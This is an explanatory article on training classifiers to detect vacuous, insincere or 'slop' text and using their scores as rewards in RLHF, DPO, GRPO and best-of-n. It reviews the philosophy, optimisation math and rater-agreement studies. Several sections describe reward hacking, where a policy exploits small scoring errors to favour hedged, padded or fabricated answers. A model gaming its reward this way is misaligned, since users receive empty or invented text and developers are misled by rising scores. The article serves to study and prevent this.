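# Training classifiers for vacuous or insincere text and using their scores as rewards

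## What vacuous and insincere text is, and how a score becomes a reward

A large language model can write a fluent paragraph in answer to almost any question, even when the paragraph contains nothing useful. To reduce such text, researchers usually train a classifier, or prompt a second language model, to rate responses for substance, promotional tone or sincerity, and then use the ratings as a signal for training the first model. As with any training signal, the model learns whatever raises the score, which may differ from what the designers wanted.

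Vacuous text is fluent but gives the reader little or no information relevant to the question. Insincere text makes claims that do not follow what the writer or model takes to be true. The two often occur together, but they are separate faults, and neither is the same as being wrong or being long. Suppose a shopper asks how long a laptop's battery lasts, and the true figure is six hours.

- "About nine hours", from an assistant that misread the specification sheet, is false. It is also sincere.
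- "Battery life depends on many factors" is vacuous. It is true, and the shopper knows no more than before.
- "About six hours", from a seller who believes the figure is four and wants the sale, is insincere. The claim happens to be correct.
- "About six hours", followed by three accurate paragraphs on how lithium cells age, is merely long.

A grader needs different evidence to detect each answer. It needs the specification sheet for the false one, only the question and answer for the vacuous one, and a word count for the long one. The insincere answer is word for word what an honest seller would have written, so the grader needs some evidence of what the seller believed. Hedging, meaning wording that weakens commitment to a claim, is not a fault in itself, since a hedged answer such as "About six hours, less if you play games" can still be informative.

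### Frankfurt's account and Cohen's

Philosophers studied both kinds of text before language models existed, under the name "bullshit". *On bullshit* (Frankfurt, 1988) locates the essence of bullshit in the speaker's "indifference to how things really are". A liar must think he knows the truth in order to steer his listener away from it, whereas a bullshitter need not know the truth and does not check. The bullshitter hides the fact that he is trying neither to report the truth nor to conceal it. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about the Founding Fathers and divine guidance. The orator wants the audience to think he is a patriot and is not trying to deceive anyone about American history.

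Bullshit, in Frankfurt's sense, can be true. He compares it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing and whose fault lies in how it was made. A classifier that reads only the sentence cannot tell bullshit from an identical sincere sentence, so it will instead learn the phrases that people indifferent to the truth tend to use, which are only correlated with bullshit. Frankfurt also thought bullshit was unavoidable whenever circumstances make people talk about things they do not know, and chatbots ordinarily work in similar conditions.

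G. A. Cohen, in *Deeper into Bullshit*, replied that Frankfurt's account covers only one kind of bullshit. Frankfurt defines bullshit by the activity that produces it, while Cohen starts from the product. The kind that interested him, mostly in academic writing, is text that is unclear and that nobody can make clear, because any apparent clarification is no longer recognisable as what the author wrote. This definition doesn't depend on the author's state of mind. Cohen calls a sentence on dialectic by the philosopher Étienne Balibar a paradigm of bullshit, and adds that he knows Balibar to be an honest thinker. A speaker who cares nothing for truth may also happen to say something true, which is not bullshit in Cohen's sense.

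Cohen also offers a test, which he credits to Arthur J. Brown. If adding or removing a "not" leaves a text equally plausible to a reader, the reader has grasped no claim. The test gives only a sufficient condition, and Cohen names faults it misses, such as grossly illogical arguments and speculation that nobody could ever check. He declines to define "clear" and grants that readers with different background beliefs will apply different standards of clarity, so annotators may disagree when labeling the same text. He also makes an exception for good poetry, which may resist clarification and still be worth reading because it is suggestive.

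The two accounts lead to different classifiers. A classifier based on Frankfurt's account measures the link between what a model claims and what the model treats as true. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this with its Bullshit Index, which is based on the correlation between a model's claims and the probability the model assigns to them. A classifier based on Cohen's account looks for defects in the text itself. Cohen preferred to focus on the text for a practical reason, arguing that critics should attack "the product, which is visible, and not the process, which is not".

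Liang and colleagues also took the second route. They used an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade or compare responses, to label text for empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering. Empty rhetoric is flowery language that adds no substance, and weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement. A judge can plausibly identify both from the text alone. Paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression, is harder to detect. One of their examples is "Historically, the fund has demonstrated strong returns", which palters because the writer omits the fund's high risks. A judge that didn't know about those risks would have no grounds for the label.

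Neither philosopher's account quite covers the vacuous answer about the battery. "Battery life depends on many factors" is clear, true and probably sincere, and inserting a "not" makes it false. It fails only as an answer to that question. Cohen mentions a similar case, sentences that are clear in themselves but whose point in context is obscure, though these are not his main interest. A classifier that reads responses without the questions will therefore miss much vacuous text, even if it detects Cohen's kind well.

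### Four ways to train on a score

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or borrows methods from it. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses and use them to train a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score. Finally, they optimise the language model, now called the policy, to increase the scores the reward model gives its responses.

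The usual bridge from preferences to numbers is the Bradley-Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Only the difference between the rewards matters. A gap of 0.2 corresponds to a 55 per cent chance that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 0.5 to a 62 per cent chance. Fitting the reward model means adjusting r until these predicted chances match the annotators' choices.

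A developer can use a classifier's score for substance or sincerity to label preference pairs, by sampling two responses, scoring both and marking the higher one as preferred. The developer can then train a reward model on the pairs, or skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO trains the policy on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response and lowering that of the other, and treats the policy's change from its starting probabilities as an implicit reward. Labelling usually discards the size of the gap between the scores, so a response that won by 0.01 counts the same as one that won by 2. Lambert describes reducing ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" as the most common practice.

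The score can also serve directly as a scalar reward. The policy writes responses, the classifier scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) compares the reward with the forecast of a second network, the value function, and clips its updates to limit how far the policy moves on each batch. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the second network. It samples several responses to one prompt and compares them with each other. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the resulting "advantage" of a response as

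advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise in the scores. If four responses score 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.02, the last one gets an advantage of about 1.7, the same as if it had scored 3.00. When nothing else separates the responses in a group, a trivial preference for some turn of phrase can therefore affect training as much as a large and well-founded one. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division.

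A developer who already has a reward may prefer to add the new score as a penalty: total reward = main reward − λ × vacuity score, where λ sets the weight. Again, only the differences between answers' scores matter. If the main reward favours a vacuous answer over a substantive one by 0.5, λ must be large enough to make the vacuous answer's penalty more than 0.5 larger, or the vacuous answer will not rank below the substantive one.

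The last use of the score is as a filter, known as best-of-n sampling. The model writes n responses, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Doing this while serving users doesn't change the model. Developers can also fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring responses, which is called rejection sampling, so the score affects its training.

### How a small error comes to dominate

A policy with no restraint except the score can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. The usual restraint is a KL penalty, a training cost for moving away from the starting model's distribution of responses. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use one. The developer maximises

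average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average over the policy's own responses of the logarithm of new probability divided by old. A small β makes drift cheap. Rafailov and colleagues, following earlier work, give the exact solution of this problem. For each response y to a given prompt,

final probability of y = starting probability of y × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

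where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The term to watch is the exponential. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, worked out what it does at a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used. Take two responses that start out equally likely and differ in reward by 0.1. At the optimum the higher-scoring one is more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

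An invented example shows this even with a much gentler β of 0.1. Suppose the model can answer the battery question with a specific answer, a padded answer that buries the figure in filler, or an answer so hedged that it commits to nothing. The classifier mistakenly gives the padded and hedged answers slightly better scores than the specific one.

| Answer | Starting share | Score | exp((score − 1.0) / 0.1) | Share × exponential | Final share |
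|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 60% | 1.0 | 1 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Padded | 30% | 1.2 | 7.4 | 2.22 | 13% |
| Hedged | 10% | 1.5 | 148 | 14.84 | 84% |

(Subtracting 1.0 from every score changes nothing, since Z absorbs it.)

Before training, the model gives one hedged answer for every six specific ones. At the optimum, it gives about 25 hedged answers for every specific one. The error behind this shift is modest. The hedged answer scores 0.5 higher than the specific one, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a 62 to 38 preference, a split that would look like ordinary disagreement between annotators. The error would also be hard to spot in the average score. If the hedged answer deserved the same 1.0 as the specific one, overscoring it would raise the starting model's average by only 0.05. During training that average climbs from 1.11 to 1.45, so the developer's chart shows steady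 improvement.

Whether the procedure helps or harms depends on the direction of the gaps between scores. Had the classifier scored the three answers 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, reversing the gaps but keeping their size, the same procedure would have given the specific answer a 94 per cent share. Had it scored all three the same, the shares would have stayed at 60, 30 and 10, because, as GX-Chen and colleagues show, equal rewards leave the ratio between two responses unchanged, whatever the value of β. A score that doesn't distinguish vacuous answers from specific ones therefore does neither harm nor good by this route, but one that slightly favours vacuous answers does a great deal of harm.

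A stronger KL penalty limits the harm from mistaken scores, but it also limits the improvement from correct ones. With β at 1, training on the mistaken scores leaves the three answers at 53, 32 and 15 per cent, which is tolerable, but training on the correct scores raises the specific answer only from 60 to 66 per cent. GX-Chen and colleagues also give the break-even β, which is the reward gap divided by the logarithm of the ratio of starting probabilities. For the specific and hedged answers it is 0.5 / ln 6, or about 0.28, and below that value the hedged answer becomes the more likely of the two. Best-of-n has no β, but raising n has a similar effect to lowering β. Keeping the top-scoring of 4 samples returns the hedged answer 34 per cent of the time, and keeping the top-scoring of 16 returns it 81 per cent of the time.

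The formula describes a perfectly optimised policy, and real training runs stop short of that. A real policy also uses the same parameters for every question, so a habit it learns on one question may spread to others, or training on the others may counteract it. The 84 per cent is best read as the value that training moves towards rather than a forecast of where a particular run will end.

Researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure, or while harming it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it in terms of the gap between the true objective and its proxy. Optimisation shifts probability towards responses that score high on the proxy while their true value falls. The survey counts verbosity bias, a preference for longer text than the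 content justifies, among the most common forms, which exploit surface features. Lambert lists uninformative answers, including repetitive and hedging ones, as a common sign of over-optimisation in early chat models. He also distinguishes the problem from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, whereas a policy that hacks its reward earns more reward even on new prompts, but that reward is the wrong target.

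Testing on more held-out prompts will therefore not reveal the problem if the starting model still writes the responses. Such a fixed set of test responses is the audit distribution, and in the invented example the hedging error affects one in ten of them. The responses that the policy writes after training form the policy-induced distribution, where the same error affects more than eight in ten. Wang and colleagues add that strong optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where its scores are least reliable. So the classifier may also make mistakes on the new responses that no audit of the old ones could have found.

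## Whether people and language models agree on which text is empty

A score for substance is useful as a reward only if it ranks substantive answers above vacuous ones. Developers usually check the ranking against human judgement, which assumes that people agree on which texts are empty. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) tested whether professional editors agree and whether language models can reproduce their judgements. The editors hardly agreed on which texts were slop, meaning generic, low-quality text usually associated with AI. They agreed more on which passages were at fault, though by less than the headline figures suggest.

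### Seven kinds of fault

The researchers first surveyed 19 people from fields such as language technology, writing, linguistics and philosophy. Eleven had seen the word "slop" before. Each gave a definition and listed the features they associate with it. Irrelevance came up in nine answers, factual errors and repetition in seven each, poor coherence in six and low density in five. The researchers then merged overlapping features, which left seven codes in three themes.

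| Theme | Code | What an editor marks |
|---|---|---|
| Information utility | Density | Many words, little content |
| | Relevance | Material that does not serve the question or purpose |
| Information quality | Factuality | False, invented or misleading claims |
| | Bias | One-sided claims, or no point of view where the text needs one |
| Style quality | Structure | Repetition and formulaic patterns |
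| | Coherence | Sentences or arguments that don't follow from each other |
| | Tone | Unnatural phrasing, wordiness, needless jargon, an unsuitable voice |

Two of the seven codes, density and relevance, cover vacuous text. Under the editors' guide, a reply to "How can I improve my marathon time?" that lists the health benefits of running fails on relevance, much as "Battery life depends on many factors" does. The other five codes concern different faults, so a text can be slop without being vacuous. The codes also overlap. Wordiness belongs to tone, but the guide describes it as too many words for the information conveyed, which is nearly the definition of low density, so two editors who dislike the same padding could file it under different codes.

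### How far the editors agreed

Three copy-editors, each with at least 15 years' experience, read news articles averaging 871 words and answers to search queries averaging 55 words. People wrote some of the articles, and language models wrote the rest. For each text, the editors first said whether it was slop, then highlighted the faulty passages and assigned one or more codes to each passage. After several rounds of discussion to align their use of the guide, all three read the same 55 or so texts.

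Raw agreement is a poor summary of such data, because two people who answer at random will often agree. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both correct for this with the same formula,

(p − e) / (1 − e)

where p is the share of texts on which two raters agree and e is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The two statistics differ in how they estimate e. Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, give both versions. If the raters say "yes" at rates a and b, kappa uses e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). AC1 uses e = 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of a and b.

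The choice between kappa and AC1 matters a lot when "yes" is rare. The published figures for two of the editors, A and B, on the density code match the following counts. Both marked 1 text as low density, only one of them marked 3 others (split two and one), and neither marked the remaining 51. They agreed on 52 of 55 texts, or 94.5 per cent. Chance agreement is 91.3 per cent under kappa's formula, which gives a kappa of 0.37. Under AC1's formula it is 8.7 per cent, which gives an AC1 of 0.94. Agreement on the 51 texts that neither editor marked counts towards AC1 but adds almost nothing to kappa. Someone building a detector for vacuous text would care most about the four texts that at least one editor marked, and the two editors agreed on one of them.

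*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that kappa and AC1 values are not comparable, and that the usual labels for kappa values ("fair", "moderate" and so on) should not be applied to AC1. The same ratings can therefore seem to show good or poor agreement depending on which statistic is reported.

| Editors | Slop label, kappa | Slop label, AC1 | Overlap of highlights | Density, kappa | Density, AC1 |
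|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −0.12 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| A and C | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| B and C | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

The editors applied the slop label to 36 per cent of texts on average. That is too common to explain much of the poor kappa, which Shaib and colleagues attribute to few texts receiving the label. At that rate, the AC1 values imply that pairs of editors agreed on roughly 50 to 57 per cent of texts, while people labelling at random at the same rate would agree on 54 per cent. Agreement was somewhat better for news alone, with kappa from −0.15 to 0.29 and AC1 from 0.12 to 0.42.

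Density has an AC1 of 0.55 across all three editors, which the researchers count as dependable. But the table shows that most of this agreement is between A and B, who mainly agreed in not using the code, while C evidently used it on nearly half of the texts. The three-way kappa is only 0.17.

The overlap scores for highlights also overstate agreement. They are meant to show how much of one editor's highlighting another editor shared, but the published algorithm, applied to the articles paragraph by paragraph, gives a perfect 1.0 whenever both editors left the text unmarked. A highlighted about 125 tokens (words or pieces of words) per article and B about 52. Even if all of B's highlights fell inside A's, B would have covered only about 40 per cent of what A marked, so paragraphs that neither marked probably raised this pair's score of 0.80 considerably. The scores of 0.64 and 0.67 for the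 pairs involving C, who marked far more text, are probably closer to the real agreement on where the faults lie.

Readers outside the profession don't share one idea of slop either. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) studied how everyday users talk about AI slop online. Some complained about its defects or about algorithms promoting it, while others enjoyed it and called it a guilty pleasure. The paper concludes that a definition based on low quality alone leaves out much of what users mean.

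### Which faults go with the label

The editors disagreed about which texts were slop, but they were more likely to label a text slop if it had more highlights. The correlation was 0.70 for news and 0.51 for answers. Shaib and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to predict the yes-or-no label from how often each code appeared. Across all the texts, each of the seven codes raised the predicted probability of the label, and relevance, density and tone had the largest coefficients.

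In news, the significant predictors were density, relevance, bias, coherence and tone, while in answers to search queries they were factuality and structure. The researchers suggest that short answers are too brief for density, relevance or tone to matter much. A classifier trained on news labels would therefore learn to penalise padding and flat prose, and might poorly predict what readers dislike in a two-sentence answer.

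The codes that predict the label also vary by editor. For news, density, relevance, factuality and bias predicted editor A's label. Density was the only significant predictor for B, and no code was significant for C. The researchers conclude that the editors converge on wordiness as a core sign of slop, but C's results don't support that, and B seldom used the density code on the shared texts.

### Counting information automatically

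Shaib and colleagues measured density with two formulas, which give the same answer every time even if editors disagree. The first is surprisal, which comes from information theory. *Surprise! Uniform Information Density Isn't the Whole Story* (2024) defines a word's surprisal as its negative log probability given the words before it, and treats this as one way to measure the information the word carries. Suppose a model gives "six" a probability of 1/8 after "The battery lasts", and gives "many" a probability of 1/2 after "Battery life depends on". In base 2, "six" carries 3 bits and "many" carries 1, so the more informative word scores higher, as it should. But surprisal measures how hard a word was to predict, whether or not it helps answer the question. "Nine" might score as high as "six" and be false, and "purple" would score far higher and be nonsense.

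Shaib and colleagues used GPT-2 to compute a related quantity, token entropy, the expected surprisal of the next word given the model's predictions. They measured its average and its variation over each text. They took a high average to indicate low density, although unpredictable text is usually considered informative, so it is worth checking the measure's direction on known examples before reusing it. The reason to measure variation is the uniform information density hypothesis, which holds that language users prefer to spread information evenly. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis* (2021) found that people judge sentences with uneven information less acceptable, but this is evidence about how natural a sentence seems, and an empty sentence can seem natural.

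The second formula is propositional idea density, the number of propositions in a text divided by the number of words. Brown, Snodgrass and colleagues (2008), in *Automatic measurement of propositional idea density from part-of-speech tagging*, built a program, CPIDR, that estimates it from grammar. Verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions, conjunctions and numerals each count as a proposition, and adjustment rules then correct the total. Articles such as "the" don't count, and neither do nouns. Applied by hand, the rules give:

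- "The battery lasts six hours" has five words and two propositions ("lasts" and "six"), so its density is 2/5, or 0.40.
- "Battery life depends on many factors" has six words and three propositions ("depends", "on" and "many"), so its density is 3/6, or 0.50.

The vacuous sentence scores higher, and padding raises its score further. "Battery life really depends on very many factors" has a density of 5/8, or 0.63, because "really" and "very" each count as an idea. Hedges can raise or lower the score, depending on their grammar. "Perhaps the battery lasts six hours" rises to 0.50 because "perhaps" is an adverb, while "The battery may last six hours" falls to 0.33 because "may" adds a word but no idea. The program also does not penalize most repetition, since it rejects repeated ideas only in a special mode for transcribed speech (Covington, 2012, *CPIDR® 5.1 User Manual*).

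Brown and colleagues report that CPIDR's counts correlated at 0.97 with the consensus of two human raters over 80 speech samples, whereas five raters correlated with each other at about 0.82. This shows that the program counts propositions well, though using total counts would have helped to raise the correlation, because longer samples contain more propositions. The result is little evidence of whether the propositions are worth reading. *A machine learning approach to predicting psychosis using semantic density* found a correlation of only 0.05 between idea density and a measure designed to detect speech with little content, in a sample of 30 people.

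### Models as judges of slop

Formulas of this kind predicted the editors' labels poorly. Shaib and colleagues trained simple classifiers on several sets of features, and the set that worked best across all the texts contained only syntactic measures, such as sentence-tree depth and noun-phrase length. Its AUROC was 0.64 with logistic regression and 0.68 with a second method. AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen slop text above a randomly chosen non-slop text, so 0.5 is guessing. Scores from a reward model for writing quality also correlated only weakly with the label, at 0.25 for news and 0.15 for answers.

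The researchers then gave the editors' guide to three language models and asked for a yes or no on each text. Kappa against the editors was 0.01 for GPT-5, −0.01 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.03 for o3-mini. GPT-5 flagged only 8 per cent of texts, o3-mini 7 per cent and DeepSeek-V3 3 per cent, while the editors flagged about 34 per cent. When GPT-5 flagged a text, it was right 38 per cent of the time, barely better than picking texts at random. But the editors' kappa with one another was also close to zero, so no judge could have matched all three editors.

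Asking for the faulty passages worked no better. In the results table, GPT-5's highlights with the full guide had a precision of 0.14 (the share of its highlighted characters that editors had also highlighted) and a recall of 0.11 (the share of the editors' highlighted characters that it found). The accompanying text gives 0.08 and 0.12. With five worked examples in the prompt, the figures are 0.13 and 0.10 in the table, but 0.13 and 0.19 in the text. All of these are low, and GPT-5 chose mostly the same passages with or without examples.

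Fine-tuning helped a little. According to the main table, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, trained on the editors' highlights and a similar set of edits, reached a precision of 0.32 and a recall of 0.30. The appendix gives a precision of 0.33, a recall of 0.22 and an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.26. That F1 score matches the appendix's precision and recall, so 0.22 is probably the correct recall.

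Asking GPT-5 about one code at a time gave the most encouraging result. It marked at least one passage in 80 per cent of articles, compared with 82 per cent for the editors, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.83. But picking 80 per cent of the articles at random would give an expected precision of 0.82 and recall of 0.80. Asking separate questions corrected GPT-5's tendency to mark too few articles, but these figures don't show that it could tell which articles were faulty.

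The results for individual codes are harder to interpret. Shaib and colleagues report an F1 of 0.90 for whether an article contains low density. But according to their appendix, GPT-5 marked low density in every article and the editors marked it in 32 per cent, and F1 cannot exceed 0.48 at those rates. The highlighted passages matched poorly, with precision averaging 0.16 and recall 0.03. Density matched best of the seven codes, with a precision of 0.26 and a recall of 0.08.

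### Judges of informativeness, then and now

Earlier models had a different weakness, which was overrating sentences that sound deep but mean nothing. In *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023) asked models to rate the profoundness of such sentences, including "Consciousness is the growth of coherence, and of us". On a scale from 1 to 5, people gave them 2.56 on average and GPT-4 gave them 3.70. Including a few rated examples in the prompt brought GPT-4's ratings into line with people's, but asking it to reason step by step did not.

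GPT-4 overrated mundane and motivational sentences about as much as nonsense. This finding is more important for training because only differences between scores matter in a reward, so overrating all sentences equally does no harm. Most of the other models, including Llama 2, overrated nonsense more than other sentences, so using their scores as rewards would push a policy towards nonsense.

An LLM judge can also score fabricated summaries above ones written by people. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) had an LLM judge score summaries of news stories. Summaries written by people got 0.234 when the judge could see the context and 0.117 when it could not. Summaries that invented a conspiracy theory got 0.703 with the context and 0.777 without it, so a policy trained on those scores would learn to fabricate.

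Shaib and colleagues tested GPT-5 and other models from 2025 or earlier, which much stronger models have since replaced. Evidence from 2026 is mixed and comes from other tasks. *COMPREHEND* (2026) asked crowd workers and GPT-5.4 mini to rate how informative texts were relative to a shared prompt. The model's ratings correlated better with the workers' ratings than the workers' ratings did with each other, though the model underrated some texts. However, the researchers used Claude Code, an AI agent, to identify low-quality workers, and removing workers flagged by one language model may raise agreement with another. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026), people's ratings of the overall quality of research ideas correlated with each other at 0.501 and with the language-model judge's at only 0.307. The judge was compared with the average of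 three people's ratings, which should have made a high correlation easier to reach.

Agreement is much higher when the question is narrow. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) measured agreement on whether a response committed one particular violation from a rubric, and *SlopShape* (2026) measured it on specific features of commercial web posts. The SlopShape figures rest on 12 posts and two annotators affiliated with the company involved. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) falls in between. Its annotators chose among four categories for what happened to a model's claim after a user disputed it.

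| Source | What raters judged | People with people | Judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SlopShape* | Specific features of a post | kappa 0.94 | kappa 0.95 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | One named violation | kappa 0.76 | kappa 0.71 |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | Four possible outcomes for a claim | kappa 0.54 | kappa 0.52 |
| *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature* | Overall quality of an idea | correlation 0.50 | correlation 0.31 |
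| Shaib and colleagues | Slop or not | kappa −0.12 to 0.11 | kappa 0.01 (GPT-5) |

Even when the two numbers in a row are similar, the judge may be less reliable than a person, and the remaining disagreement may not come only from the difficulty of the question. In the third row, the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, matched the two human annotators only 44.9 per cent of the time on responses where both had chosen the same one of the four outcomes, so it was making errors of its own on cases that people found clear. Agreement rose to 85.2 per cent when the choice was only whether the model kept or dropped its claim.

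### How accurate a classifier can be

Disagreement between raters limits the accuracy that any classifier can achieve against their labels. Suppose that a share m of all editors would call a given text slop. The best a classifier can do is give the majority's answer, which matches a randomly chosen editor with probability m or 1 − m, whichever is larger. Two randomly chosen editors agree with probability m² + (1 − m)². If p is the average agreement between editors over all texts, it follows that

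highest possible accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2p − 1)) / 2

For the slop label, the AC1 values imply an average p of about 0.54, which puts the limit at 64 per cent. The editors rejected the label 64 per cent of the time, so a classifier that never flags anything also scores 64 per cent. For news alone, p is about 0.60 and the limit is 72 per cent, while never flagging scores 66 per cent. These estimates are rough because there were so few shared texts and only three editors, but they leave little room for a better model to improve. In *EUDAIMONIA*, where people agreed on 88.9 per cent of cases, the same formula gives a limit of 94 per cent.

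The limit applies to matching one editor at a time. If editors differ because each is sometimes careless, averaging their labels gives a steadier target, and a classifier trained on many such labels can be more reliable than any single editor. *COMPREHEND* found that its judge correlated better with averaged human scores than with individual ones. Averaging doesn't help in the same way when editors apply different standards. The three editors together marked low density in about 27 of the shared texts. A and B accounted for 4 of these and C alone marked the rest, so a density classifier trained on the pooled marks would mostly learn C's standards.

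Differences of this sort may be common among ordinary readers too. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) cites an analysis of 115 people who vote on chatbot answers. The average voter's ranking of the models had a correlation of only 0.04 with the ranking from everyone's votes.

A developer can avoid the low limit by asking about something countable, but then has to show that the count is related to emptiness. *SlopBench* scores 18 recent models on excess length, repeated openings, uniform paragraph lengths and stock phrases, but not on relevance or information density. Its scores had a correlation of −0.115 with the results of blind votes on which text was sloppier. A strongly negative correlation would have supported the scores, but there were too few votes to settle the matter. A simulation in which all 18 models were equally sloppy produced nearly as wide a spread of ratings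 as the actual votes.

*Science or Slop?* (2026) has better support for its score, which uses recurring weaknesses to estimate whether a scientific paper is AI-generated. Among papers written by people, those that peer reviewers rated higher, including for soundness and contribution, had lower scores. Peer reviewers have a fairly definite idea of what a paper is supposed to contribute, but the editors reading news articles may not have had such a definite idea of what an article should contribute.

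## Classifiers trained on hedging, puffery, evasion and poor writing

The editors who disagreed about slop were answering a broad question. Other researchers have asked people narrower questions, such as whether a sentence hedges, whether an encyclopedia article promotes its subject, or whether a politician answered a question. People agree on these far more often, and classifiers trained on their labels do much better than chance. But the classifiers do worse on unfamiliar kinds of text, and evidence from earnings calls suggests that they mistake many honest hedges for evasion.

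### Hedges and weasel words

Much of the early work on hedging goes back to a competition described in *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010), in which teams had to find sentences with uncertain information in biology papers and Wikipedia. The Wikipedia data came from paragraphs that the site's editors had tagged for weasel words, including unsourced opinions. Two linguists marked the exact weasel words or phrases, and a third settled their disagreements. A sentence counted as uncertain if it contained at least one marked word or phrase. The sample deliberately included sentences in which typical weasel words don't signal uncertainty, which a plain word list would misclassify.

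The best system for detecting uncertain sentences in biology papers reached an F1 score of 0.86, and the best for Wikipedia reached 0.60. The Wikipedia system found 52 per cent of the uncertain sentences, and 72 per cent of the sentences it flagged were uncertain. Hedges in biology papers follow fairly simple patterns, with words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely". The Wikipedia label also covers "some people", "legendary", "clearly" and "it is known", so it combines hedging with puffery and missing sources.

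Katerenchuk and Levitan (2024), in *You should probably read this*, later raised the Wikipedia score to 0.70 with a small neural network. They also trained a model on only each word's part of speech, such as noun or adverb. It scored 0.56, compared with 0.38 for flagging every sentence, and would have placed sixth in the 2010 competition. A classifier can therefore do fairly well on this task using grammatical patterns alone, without access to what the sentence claims.

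### Promotional language

Wikipedia's editors also tag articles for "peacock" wording, which praises a subject without giving facts. In 2024 the Wikimedia Foundation's *[WE1.2.4] Detecting Peacock behavior with LLMs* tested whether a model could find such articles well enough to prompt editors to revise them. The targets were precision above 0.70 and recall above 0.50. The test set had 261 tagged articles and 261 clean ones.

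A fine-tuned BERT model, a small language model that reads text but does not generate it, had a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.40. It flagged about 104 tagged articles and about 40 clean ones. The best prompted language model, Aya 23, did only slightly better than guessing, with a precision of 0.54 and a recall of 0.24. It flagged about 63 tagged articles and 53 clean ones.

Even BERT's precision depends on half the test articles being promotional. If one article in twenty were promotional, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.12, so most flagged articles would be clean. If a developer uses such a model to penalize puffery, most penalties will be mistakes once the policy has mostly stopped writing it.

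The Wikimedia Foundation later renamed the model "Tone" and planned to use it to highlight puffery for new editors to revise. It asked volunteers to review the model and ran an A/B test of the resulting feature, Tone Check, before offering it as a default on partner wikis. A policy trained with such a model's scores as rewards could not ignore mistaken scores the way an editor can ignore a mistaken suggestion.

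*Hype or not?* (2025) presents guidelines for deciding whether an adjective in a text from the US National Institutes of Health is hype, starting with words that claim novelty. The results suggest that formal guidelines may help people label such words reliably. But the paper notes that the right label may depend on knowledge of the field and of the time. A method that was "novel" when the researchers wrote about it may be routine now, and a classifier can't determine from the sentence alone whether the method was new at the time.

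### Evasive answers in political interviews

Evasion comes closer to vacuity, because an evasive reply may be fluent and true without answering the question. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect evasion automatically. It cites earlier research by Peter Bull, which found that politicians give explicit answers to only 39 to 46 per cent of questions in televised interviews, while other interviewees manage 70 to 89 per cent.

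Their data come from 287 interviews with four US presidents. ChatGPT split multi-part questions into about 3,400 single questions with their answers. Three trained annotators corrected the splits and labelled each answer, under the supervision of an expert with a background in political science. The annotators chose among nine labels, and each label belongs to one of three classes. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) gives the mapping:

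| Class | Labels |
|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit answer |
| Ambivalent | Implicit answer, general answer, dodging, deflection, partial answer |
| Clear non-reply | Declining to answer, claiming ignorance, asking for clarification |

Annotators agreed far more than they did on slop. *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports a Fleiss kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, of 0.64 for the three classes and 0.48 for the nine labels. Annotators almost never confused a clear reply with a clear non-reply (kappa 0.97). They had more trouble telling a clear reply from an ambivalent one (kappa 0.71).

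The best system reached a macro-F1 of 0.89 on the three classes and 0.68 on the nine labels. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each class, so rare classes count as much as common ones. The median system scored 0.72 on the three classes, according to *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026). A prediction counted as correct if it matched any annotator's label, so the 0.89 overstates how often the best system would match one particular reader.

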